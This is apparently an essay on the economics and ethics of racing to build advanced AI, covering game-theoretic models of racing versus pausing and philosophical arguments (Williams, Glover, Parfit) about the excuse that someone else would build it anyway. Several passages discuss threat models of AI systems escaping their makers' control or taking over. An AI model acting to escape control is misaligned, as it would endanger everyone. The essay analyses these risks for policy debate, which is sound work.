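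Both clauses rest on a sensible idea when the risk is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, a second model's refusal hardly hinders them, but its developer may lose customers. The replacement fraction is close to 1. When the risk is loss of control, however, a rival's uncontrolled system doesn't make a company's own system any safer to release, and the two systems may be separate chances of disaster. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing the second raises the total chance from 10% to 19%.

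### The saviour premium

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, gives a formula for the extra incentive to be first that a developer has if it thinks itself safer than its rival. He calls this incentive the saviour premium:

saviour premium = D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

D is the developer's loss from a catastrophe, whoever caused it. Suppose D is 200, and a company puts its own chance of deploying the technology safely at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.6. If the company goes first, its expected loss from catastrophe is 0.3 × 200, or 60. If the rival goes first, the company's expected loss is 0.4 × 200, or 80. The company gains 20 by going first, on top of any profit. In the accounting used earlier, the replacement fraction is 0.4 divided by 0.3, or 1.33, so holding back would increase the expected harm.

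This premium lowers the threshold at which the company is willing to deploy, and it grows with the size of the disaster. If D were 2,000, the premium would be 200. A company that believes itself safer than its rivals therefore has more reason to hurry the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be.

If the two companies agreed about who was safer, only the safer one would have this reason to hurry. The other's premium would be −20, and it would do better to let the safer company go first. But if each company rates itself 0.7 and the other 0.6, each has a premium of 20, and neither will let the other go first. If the true figure is 0.65 for both, both companies are mistaken, and it makes no difference to safety who wins.

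Overconfidence makes this worse. If three companies all have a true chance of 0.65 and judge their rivals correctly, but rate themselves at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, then with D at 200 their premiums are −10, 10 and 30. The company that most overrates its own safety has the strongest motive to be first, although it is no safer than the others.

The premium also leaves out how the race affects each company's care. Suppose the company with a 0.7 chance of a safe outcome joins a race against the rival with a 0.6 chance, and each is equally likely to win. If nothing else changes, the overall chance of a safe outcome rises from 60% to 65%. If competition makes both companies hurry and lowers each one's chance by five percentage points, the overall chance falls back to 60%. If it lowers each chance by more than five points, the careful company has made a catastrophe more likely by joining.

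In a race to the top, the careful company's presence would make its rival safer. There is some evidence that this happens. Soon after Anthropic committed in the September essay to giving outside evaluators permanent access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But both companies also wrote policies that let them relax their precautions because of a competitor. Promising to admit evaluators is much easier than delaying a model, so the policies seem a better guide to what happens when safety and speed conflict.

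### Judging one's own safety

The argument depends on companies judging their own safety correctly, which they are badly placed to do. In the September essay, as Bauschard quotes it, Amodei predicts that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) Yet he also writes that incidents like the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may still be more careful than Chinese ones, but "carefully preventing" overstates what he reports.

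Greenblatt thinks Amodei's January essay implies that Anthropic could keep the risk under control if it had a small lead. Greenblatt disagrees, and would put the chance of AI systems taking over at perhaps 20% even in the fairly hopeful case where Anthropic was three months ahead. He thinks a lead of two or three years, well spent on safety, would make the chance substantially lower, but he doesn't expect anyone to get that long. Another reader replied that Amodei hadn't made such a strong claim. Amodei writes that only legislation can solve the problem, which suggests he sees serious danger even with a responsible company in the lead.

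Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover at about 40% across all scenarios and 20% if Anthropic leads, so someone could accept his figures and still want Anthropic to take part and lead. Even so, the safest company in the race could still be exposing everyone to a 20% risk of takeover.

Safety-minded companies also have a financial reason to believe they must be at the frontier for the world's sake, whether or not it is true. The belief lets them raise capital, sell their models and pay their staff with a clear conscience. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and tells investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. Alberto notes that some readers took the September essay for marketing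 ahead of the share sale, and Quartz thought the January essay also read as "a positioning statement".

A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would suit whichever company was ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably means this as reassurance, but it might not persuade a company in fifth place. On the other hand, a company is unlikely to attract investors by warning that products like its own might soon wreck the internet.

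Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, to make choices that fit its mission, and that its calls for regulation have brought accusations of hype and of trying to capture regulators. Accepting these losses and accusations is better evidence of sincerity than writing essays. It doesn't show that Anthropic is right about how safe it is, because sincere people can also overrate themselves.

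The embedded evaluators could help with this. Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. With evaluators inside several companies, outsiders could begin to compare the companies, and none would have to judge its own saviour premium. Even good practices might not be enough to control a system much more capable than today's.

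In November Amodei added a commitment that the comparison with rivals can't explain. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, but writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Suppose Anthropic gave itself only a 0.2 chance of safety and its rivals 0.1. With D at 200, its saviour premium would still be 20, so on that comparison alone it should hurry. If Anthropic would stop instead, it must think that at some level of danger, being safer than its rivals is not a good enough reason to build. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's one in five might think Anthropic has already reached that level.

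## Whether racing serves the racer's own interest

Governments and safety-minded companies give different reasons for racing, but both assume that stopping alone would leave them worse off. Some critics dispute this even for a purely self-interested party. They argue that racing makes disaster more likely for the winner as well as the loser, and that winning may be worth less than the racers expect.

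### Racing and having a reason to race

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race without being in a situation that rewards racing. She imagines chess champions competing fiercely at chess at an event that only gives prizes for checkers. Similarly, the speed at which companies and countries are building AI doesn't show that they benefit from it. Grace thinks this matters because people cite the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications assume that the rivals gain by racing and therefore won't stop.

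Her title refers to the wooden horse in which Greek soldiers hid to get inside Troy. In her version, several rival cities race to haul horses through their own gates, and nobody knows whether a horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. Other cities hauling in horses is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest one for itself.

The comparison leaves out the risk of a shared catastrophe. Soldiers in a neighbour's horse would burn the neighbour's city, but an AI system that escaped its makers' control might attack everyone. In that case, a city that left its own horse outside would be safe only if the others did too. Grace's earlier comparison, in Time in May 2023, includes this danger. In it, a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and everyone could reach them by stepping carefully. One person thinks sprinting might break the ice, but he also thinks he could sprint more carefully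 than Bob, and Bob might sprint. If he sprints he may drown, but he may also drown standing still if Bob sprints.

So he needs to know how likely Bob is to run, and whether his own running would make Bob run. For AI, Grace adds that it matters how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one party's precautions protect the others, and whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster. The formal models of AI races mostly differ in what they assume about these factors.

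### What a winner would have to survive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing: the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and act to survive. They argue that these premises instead support not racing.

If both are true, a state that tried to build superintelligence first might provoke a war before it finished. A nuclear-armed rival that expected its deterrent to become useless would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories while it still could. It might use a cyberattack or conventional weapons, hoping to avoid nuclear retaliation. It would hold back only if it didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know about the project, or thought it could still win. But the case for racing assumes that states understand what superintelligence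 means, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If the rival still had a chance of winning, the state that started the race might lose it.

Rendall and colleagues describe how a race could also cause a war that nobody planned. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might let machines decide when to launch its missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already crippled its forces.

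Even if the project survived its rivals, its makers could lose control of the system they built. *The Manhattan Trap* takes no position on how likely this is, but argues that a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. Only a very sudden jump in capability would give a decisive advantage, because other states could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump would also make control hardest, because people would have little time to notice and correct a problem.

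A state that kept control of the system would then have to worry about the people running it. They would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, gained through a hurried and secret project. Katzke and Futerman think American democracy probably wouldn't survive this, although protecting democracy was the reason for racing.

A state has to avoid all three of these dangers to benefit from winning. As a hypothetical example, if it won the race and had an 80% chance of avoiding each danger, it would have a 51% chance of avoiding all three.

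The argument is strong against anyone who expects a sudden, total victory, as Leopold Aschenbrenner seems to. It is weaker against Anthropic's view that the competition has no definite end and that a lead slowly compounds. The best case for racing is probably that a country might gain a serious military advantage from steady progress without frightening its rival into an attack or losing control of its AI systems. But if progress is that steady, a country in second place has time to respond and catch up, so the fear of coming second justifies less risk.

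### How much winning is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the belief that the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate everyone else. They suggest that this advantage may depend on how far ahead the winner is rather than on reaching some level of capability first. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one that was only slightly behind.

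They give several reasons why a very large lead would be hard to get. Catching up tends to be easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because followers can train on the leader's models. Governments can also steal models. In 2025, most observers put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would keep out the most capable state spies. A rival falling dangerously far behind might resort to sabotage. An army also needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, which even brilliant software can't produce quickly while robots remain limited.

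A country also gains less from racing if a rival can steal its best model, because its own progress then speeds up the rival too. The country pays for the research and bears the risk of the new model, but its lead is much shorter than it would be without theft.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI systems could soon improve their successors so quickly that the leader pulls away before anyone can copy it. But they argue that such rapid improvement would also make loss of control more likely, and that a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. They don't consider any of these points conclusive, and they leave open how much AI could speed up AI research.

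Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the common argument that haste does little harm to safety because safety researchers learn most from advanced models, so slowing down AI would slow down their work too. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level before more capable ones replace them. And making AI systems obey their developers would prevent only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they consider. It wouldn't by itself prevent deliberate misuse, a preventive war, an accumulation of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, or a gradual transfer of power to obedient machines. Preventing those takes laws and agreements, and people can't negotiate them twice as fast just because models are improving twice as fast.

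Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by changing the scores in a simple two-country game. The figures below are one country's scores. The argument depends on their order, not their exact size.

| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
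| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom row, racing no longer brings any gain if the rival holds back, so they conclude that it is not the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a country still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back (3 either way) and does better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0). With these scores, racing is still the better choice if the country has any doubt that its rival will hold back.

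To reach their conclusion, they therefore add the premise that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If one country's racing guarantees that the other will race too, racing brings a score of 1. Refraining brings 3 if the rival also refrains and 0 if it doesn't, so refraining is better if the chance that the rival also refrains is more than one in three. That requirement seems fairly modest, but it is a claim about how rivals behave, which the scores can't establish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think no country could be certain of that.

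### A catastrophe that cancels out

The formal study of AI races largely began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build AI first, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the 2016 paper as a study of how the teams' ability, hostility to one another and uncertainty affect the chance of disaster. One of the 2016 paper's less obvious results is that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. In its model, however, a catastrophe is never worse for a team than total defeat by a rival.

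In more recent models, a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. Tan argues in the May 2026 draft of his paper that the risk of catastrophe wouldn't stop the race, however terrible the catastrophe might be.

He considers two countries that could each deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The deployment is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader gains a prize V, and if it isn't, both countries lose D. The leader also pays an investment cost I. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected results are:

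leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

Suppose the chance of safety is 0.6, the prize is worth 100, the investment is 10, and each country loses 200 in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is 60 from the prize, minus 80 for the risk of catastrophe and 10 for the investment, or −30. The follower's is −80. Each country would rather lose 30 than 80, so each tries to go first, although both would prefer that nobody deployed.

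If the loss from the catastrophe is 400 instead, the leader expects −110 and the follower −160. Both are much worse off, but the gap between them is still 50. The term for the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both results and cancels out when a country compares them, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice between leading and following.

Tan describes the same thing with two thresholds for the size of the prize. Above the preemption threshold, leading is better than following. Above the survival threshold, leading is better than a world in which nothing happens. With the winner taking everything, they are:

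preemption threshold = I / π

survival threshold = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

In the example, the preemption threshold is 16.7 and the survival threshold is 150. A prize of 100 lies between them, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a country deploys even though it expects to lose by it. The width of this region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, or 133.3. (Tan's paper subtracts them in the opposite order, which would make the width negative, but his graph and argument make his meaning clear.) If D rises to 400, the survival threshold rises to 283.3 and the preemption threshold stays the same, so the region doubles in width to 266.7. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which deploying is foolish, but doesn't make either country less willing to deploy.

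Tan also assumes that deployment becomes safer the longer researchers work on safety, so his formulas show how long different parties would be willing to wait. With the prize still at 100 and D at 200, a country with no rival should wait until the chance of safety reaches 70%. If the two countries decided jointly and counted both their losses, they would wait until it reached 82%. But a country that fears its rival would rather lead than follow as soon as the chance passes 10%. If each tries to deploy just before the other, the date moves earlier until the chance of safety is 10%, when the leader and the follower both expect −180.

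By then, racing has destroyed the whole benefit of being first. At each step, a country did better by moving ahead of its rival than by letting the rival go first, yet both end up far worse off than if they had waited. In this model, the race as a whole is against both countries' interests, even though neither could help itself by stepping aside if its rival really would deploy at the same moment and with the same risk.

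### A catastrophe that deters

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find instead that if loss of control would be harmful enough, a state acting in its own interest should pause, possibly even while its rival races.

Each of two states can race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale, so C = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing even if the winner's AI is safe. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the less a head start or extra speed affects who wins.

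Suppose that the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, the formulas give the racer an 82% chance and the pausing state 18%. One state's expected results are then:

| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
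| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

The states are in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 1.6, and in an assurance game when C is between about 1.6 and about 8.9. Above that, a state is better off pausing even if its rival races, though when C is 10 it gains only 0.03 by doing so.

The size of the catastrophe, C, matters here because a state can make catastrophe less likely by pausing. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, it still wins 18% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12.3%. If C is large enough, this small reduction outweighs the pausing state's lower chance of winning.

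These thresholds depend on the assumptions. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a safe win, they would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead would lower them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing would then add less to a state's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues take this to mean that states are more willing to pause when they aren't sure that superintelligence is possible, but their formulas don't include that doubt, since one of the two states always succeeds.

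The results also change if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader starts with an advantage of 0.2 in the units of the model, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. A state that pauses loses 0.15 in speed, so the leader can pause and still have a 62% chance of beating a rival that races. It should pause if C is above about 1.4, whereas the state behind should keep racing until C is about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and its rival tries to overtake it. This resembles Amodei's advice that American companies can slow down by about as much as they lead. It also shows why he might worry about what the Chinese would do meanwhile.

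The word "pause" is misleading in this model, because it means something closer to developing AI with perfect care than to a moratorium. A state that has paused can still build superintelligence before a rival that is racing, and if both pause, one of them builds it with no risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk loosely on surveys of AI researchers. That figure also determines how much speed a state gives up by pausing, a relationship nobody has measured. The thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of when China or the United States would stop.

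The paper is a preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Another author, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

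### Why the two models disagree

In Tan's model, one of the two countries will deploy, and the danger is the same whichever does, so a country that stands aside prevents no harm. The replacement fraction is exactly 1, and the harm drops out of the decision, as it did in the accounting at the start. In the even contest just described, however, a state that pauses lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%. The replacement fraction is then 12.3 divided by 15, or about 0.82, so about 18% of the harm still counts in the decision.

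Changing this one assumption in either model produces the other's result. Suppose that, among Roussel's equally matched states, one that pauses has no chance of beating one that races. Against a racing rival, a state's expected payoff would be −0.15C if it paused and 0.425 − 0.15C if it raced. The catastrophe term cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is.

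Suppose that one of Tan's countries isn't sure what its rival will do. If it waits, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys and nobody loses anything. With his formulas and the earlier numbers, the payoff is −30 for deploying first and −80q on average for waiting, so waiting is better if q is below 37.5%. That threshold rises to 69% if D is 400 and to 94% if D is 2,000. The worse the catastrophe, the more likely the rival has to be to deploy for going first to be the better choice, and the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to that choice only if q is exactly 1.

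Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this explanation. In a nuclear standoff, he says, the fear of destruction restrains each side because a side that waits survives. With the numbers used above, the prize needed to justify striking first is 150 under his standoff formula, compared with 16.7 in the AI race, and a more destructive war would raise that threshold further. He gets this result by assuming that the other side won't strike while the first waits. A country that could rely on its AI rival to hold back while it waited would be in the same position.

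Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, have a model that includes both situations. Two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, where x is less than a half. If its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country gains by accelerating when

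(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 12. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, neither gains by accelerating first, and they are in an assurance game. But once its rival has accelerated, a country expects 70 − c if it also accelerates and 58 − c if it doesn't, so accelerating is better by 12 whatever the value of c. In this model, a large enough cost of catastrophe can deter a country from accelerating only if its rival hasn't already done so.

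Tan draws much the same distinction between his model and RAND's, saying that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while he studies a race in which the opponent is already accelerating. The distinction is fair, but it makes his conclusion narrower than it sounds. He shows that fear of a shared catastrophe won't stop a country that assumes its rival will deploy, but he leaves open whether it could help when two countries are still undecided and watching each other.

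Unlike Roussel's states, RAND's countries never have a reason to hold back while a rival accelerates, however large c is, because both countries suffer c even if the careful one wins. If they suffered c only when an accelerating country won, a careful country facing an accelerating rival would expect 58 − 0.7c, compared with 70 − c if it accelerated too. Being careful would then be better whenever c was above 40. So a careful country has a selfish reason to hold back alone only if it might win and its winning would keep everyone safe.

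Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and each country can respond to what the other did in the previous one. Suppose both agree to keep to the normal pace, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. In the example, if haste and care are equally profitable until AGI arrives, the agreement holds when c is greater than 12 times the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If that chance is 10%, c needs to exceed only 1.2, because a country that cheats probably gets just one round's head start before its rival responds. If the chance is 50%, c must exceed 6. Countries therefore find it harder to keep such an agreement as AGI gets closer, and they can't keep it at all if they can't see what the other is doing. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026)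 includes dangers that accumulate during the race and likewise finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### Facts that would favour each model

Tan and Roussel both cite recent events as support. Tan observes that competition between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster, as one would expect if the size of the disaster made no difference. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has been growing and may bring a moratorium closer. They point to the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November, and the government safety institutes that followed.

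Neither record is strong evidence. A government may race because it thinks the catastrophe will come anyway, as in Tan's model, or because it doesn't expect one. Trump has dismissed the dangers, so his enthusiasm for winning fits Roussel's model with a low value of C. Signing a declaration requires almost nothing of a country, so the 28 signatures don't show that any signatory would give up a lead in AI.

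People who do expect a serious danger are a better test. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", or a limited disaster, won't do much to slow a race unless it leads to new rules that change the racers' incentives. He thinks it could even speed up developers who believe they are safer than their rivals. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei called for a slowdown he had described as untenable in January, so a warning can change what at least one racer asks for. But he also asked for legislation, which Tan would consider a change to the incentives, and he still doesn't want American companies to slow down by more than their lead. He now seems to treat his American competitors as players in an assurance game and the Chinese as rivals who will keep racing regardless.

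A more informative test would be how a rival's pace changes when a leading developer slows down. If Chinese companies kept improving their models at the same speed, with no more care than before, that would support Tan's assumption. If they slowed down too, that would count against it, even if only because they had fewer American models to copy.

Roussel's model gains support if a careful developer can stay ahead, which depends on whether its lead is longer than the time it needs to make a system safe. A country with a six-month lead that needed two months for thorough safety work could be careful and still expect to win. But the year or two of extra safety work that Amodei wants is probably longer than the current American lead over China. A country that took the full two years while its rival raced would be unlikely to finish first, so there is little support for pausing alone in the hope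 of winning.

It also matters whether the danger ends when the first country succeeds. Tan and Roussel both assume the race stops there. If other countries deploy their own systems a few months later, and each is a separate risk, a country that stays out removes one risk even if its rival goes ahead. That would give it some reason to stay out that is missing from Tan's model. Separate risks would also weaken Roussel's case for caution, because a safe winner wouldn't protect anyone from a reckless country in second place. So far, trailing companies have usually matched the leaders within months, and the leaders haven't been able to prevent it. This makes several separate risks more plausible than one and is some evidence against the idea that the winner takes everything.

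On this evidence, the assurance game seems to describe the AI race better than either extreme, at least for a government that takes loss of control seriously. If such a government stopped alone, it probably wouldn't prevent enough of the danger to justify losing a lead. But it would gain nothing by racing against a rival it knew had stopped.

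## Whether "someone else would do it" excuses the act

A developer that could prevent little of the harm by stopping alone may have no selfish reason to stop. Whether it is wrong to go ahead is a separate question. Philosophers were discussing that question in the 1970s in connection with weapons research. They usually grant that someone else would do the work, and ask whether that excuses the act. The answer may depend on how much harm the replacement would do. It could be the same amount (a replacement fraction of 1) or more (a fraction above 1), as safety-minded AI companies believe of their rivals.

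### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, which judges an act only by its effects on everyone's welfare, and Bernard Williams attacks it. One of Williams's examples is George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and their small children are suffering as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably advance the research faster.

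A utilitarian compares what happens if George takes the job with what happens if he refuses it. Suppose George's work would do 10 units of harm. If the other man would also do 10, the harm is the same whoever takes the job, and the decision depends on lesser matters, such as which family needs the salary more. If the other man is keener and would do 15, George prevents 5 by accepting. The utilitarian then concludes that George has a duty to take the job, and that his dislike of the work counts for very little against it.

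Williams traces this answer to what he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, a person is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. George would be answerable for the extra 5 units if he refused, although another man would have done the research. Williams thinks this leaves out most people's belief that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George's opposition to these weapons is part of how he lives and what he works for. Utilitarianism requires him to set it aside whenever somebody else's plans make that useful, and Williams argues that a person who always complied would lose his integrity, meaning his actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

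In Williams's second example, Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers him a guest's privilege. If Jim shoots one villager, the other nineteen will go free, but if he declines, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams objects to the idea that the answer is obvious, though he doesn't claim that Jim should refuse. He also objects to the idea that Jim would be making the twenty deaths happen by declining, since Pedro would do the killing, for reasons of his own. Williams writes that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

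If an American company builds something dangerous because a Chinese company otherwise would, the Chinese company's plans explain why, but the American company still makes the decision to build it.

A utilitarian may reply that if George or Jim refuses, he puts his own squeamishness ahead of other people's welfare. Williams answers that this reply is circular. George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong. He doesn't experience it as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against the harm, and calling it squeamish doesn't show that the belief is mistaken.

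When the replacement would do exactly the same harm, integrity seems a good enough reason to refuse. Only George's family is worse off, and he stays true to his beliefs. Integrity is a weaker reason when the replacement would do more harm, because George's refusal then leaves strangers worse off too. Williams doesn't say how much extra harm would outweigh integrity. If a technology might kill everybody, a small difference in danger between two developers could outweigh almost anybody's integrity, provided the difference is real.

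George's case also differs from that of a safety-minded company. He would reduce the harm by doing his job less zealously than the other man, whereas the companies say they have to be at or near the frontier to have any influence, so they have to do the job well. A better comparison would be a George who planned to become the laboratory's leading scientist so that the others would copy his safety precautions.

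### What one refusal can change

Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation: *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). His main example is again a scientist who develops chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would be better off without them but says, correctly, that somebody else would take his place. Glover points out that this excuse would cover almost anything. A hired killer or a concentration camp overseer could use it, since somebody is always willing to take such jobs.

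Glover doesn't think it helps to respond with the familiar question "What if everyone did the same?" A fair description of the scientist's act has to include the fact that a qualified replacement is waiting. With that fact included, asking what would happen if everyone in that position accepted the job gives the same answer as asking what happens if he accepts it. And if the test leaves out what other people will do, following it can lead to disaster. Glover's example is a state in a balance of terror that disarms because it would be good if all states disarmed, and is then destroyed because no other state did.

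He has more hope of an answer that stays with consequences but counts more of them. Even if the weapons research would go on just the same, the scientist's choice may have other effects:

- If he refuses, he can look for useful work instead. The other applicants may not care whether their work is useful, so society loses more when he takes the job than when one of them does.
- Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he joins it. If he turns the job down on principle, he does a little to discredit it, whereas a rejected applicant merely complains about the lack of jobs.
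- He can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he has to deceive his employers every day, and he may find it hard to keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life.

The effects on others can grow through what Glover calls spirals, such as a run on a currency, in which each person's choice depends on how many have already chosen the same way. In an invented case, ten chemists can do the job. The second will refuse if one colleague has refused, the third if two have, and so on. If the first refuses, nobody takes the job. If he accepts, he may conclude that someone else would have taken it anyway, since the other nine would all have accepted if nobody had refused. He would be wrong, because his refusal would have led them all to refuse.

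Glover admits that people usually can't tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow, and that side effects won't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no prospect of other useful work might do better, on balance, to take the job. A famous one, such as Bertrand Russell, could have a much larger effect by refusing. The few companies at the frontier of AI are closer to Russell's position, so they have less reason than most people to assume that nobody would respond to what they did.

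Glover thinks the scientist should take the job if all the side effects still favour it. He considers an alternative he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. Glover objects that someone who follows this principle avoids doing wrong himself, but others will probably suffer as a result. He compares such a person to an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

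Glover isn't persuaded by Williams's defence of moral feelings either. An atheist raised to attend church may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, but he loses no integrity by ignoring the feeling. George might likewise decide that his reluctance is a poor guide in unusual circumstances. Glover suggests that people resist this conclusion partly because they confuse judging an act with judging a person. We can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot a villager and still think he chose wrongly.

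Glover and Williams differ most over cases where the replacement would do more harm. Glover thinks George should take the job if the other man really would do more harm and no side effect outweighed the difference. If the two would do equal harm, Glover lets side effects decide, and most of those he lists are reasons to refuse.

### Harm that people do together

In a race, rivals are usually building the technology already, so the excuse becomes that one more builder makes no difference, or hardly any. Glover shows what is wrong with "hardly any" by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. A week later, feeling guilty, they return to find a hundred bowls of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, though the villagers are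 as hungry as before. Glover concludes, in what he calls the principle of divisibility, that where harm is a matter of degree, someone who contributes a hundredth of it is responsible for that hundredth, even if nobody could notice his part alone.

The principle covers a company that adds a little to a growing danger, such as by shortening the time between model releases by a few days. It doesn't cover an act that adds nothing. Parfit (1984) discusses such acts in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on mistakes in moral arithmetic. In one of his examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Considering only the difference each gunman made leads to the plainly absurd conclusion that neither did any harm, since the victim would have died anyway. Parfit's remedy is to look at sets of acts as well as single ones. An act that makes no difference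 by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who together harm the victim are the smallest group of whom it is true that, if they had all acted differently, he would not have been harmed.

Parfit's account applies to the game in which five states could each build a dangerous technology. Once all five have built it, each can truthfully claim that the damage would have happened even if it had refrained. But there would have been no damage if all five had refrained, so on this account they did the harm together, and none of them is excused by what the other four did.

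Parfit's principle fits George's case less well. If George takes the job, he is the only one doing the research, and the keener chemist is still unemployed. Any group whose refusal would have prevented the research has to include that chemist, who so far has only been willing to do it. It seems wrong to count him among the people who did the harm. The principle is therefore a better answer to "they are doing it too" than to "they would do it if I didn't", and developers tend to use the two interchangeably.

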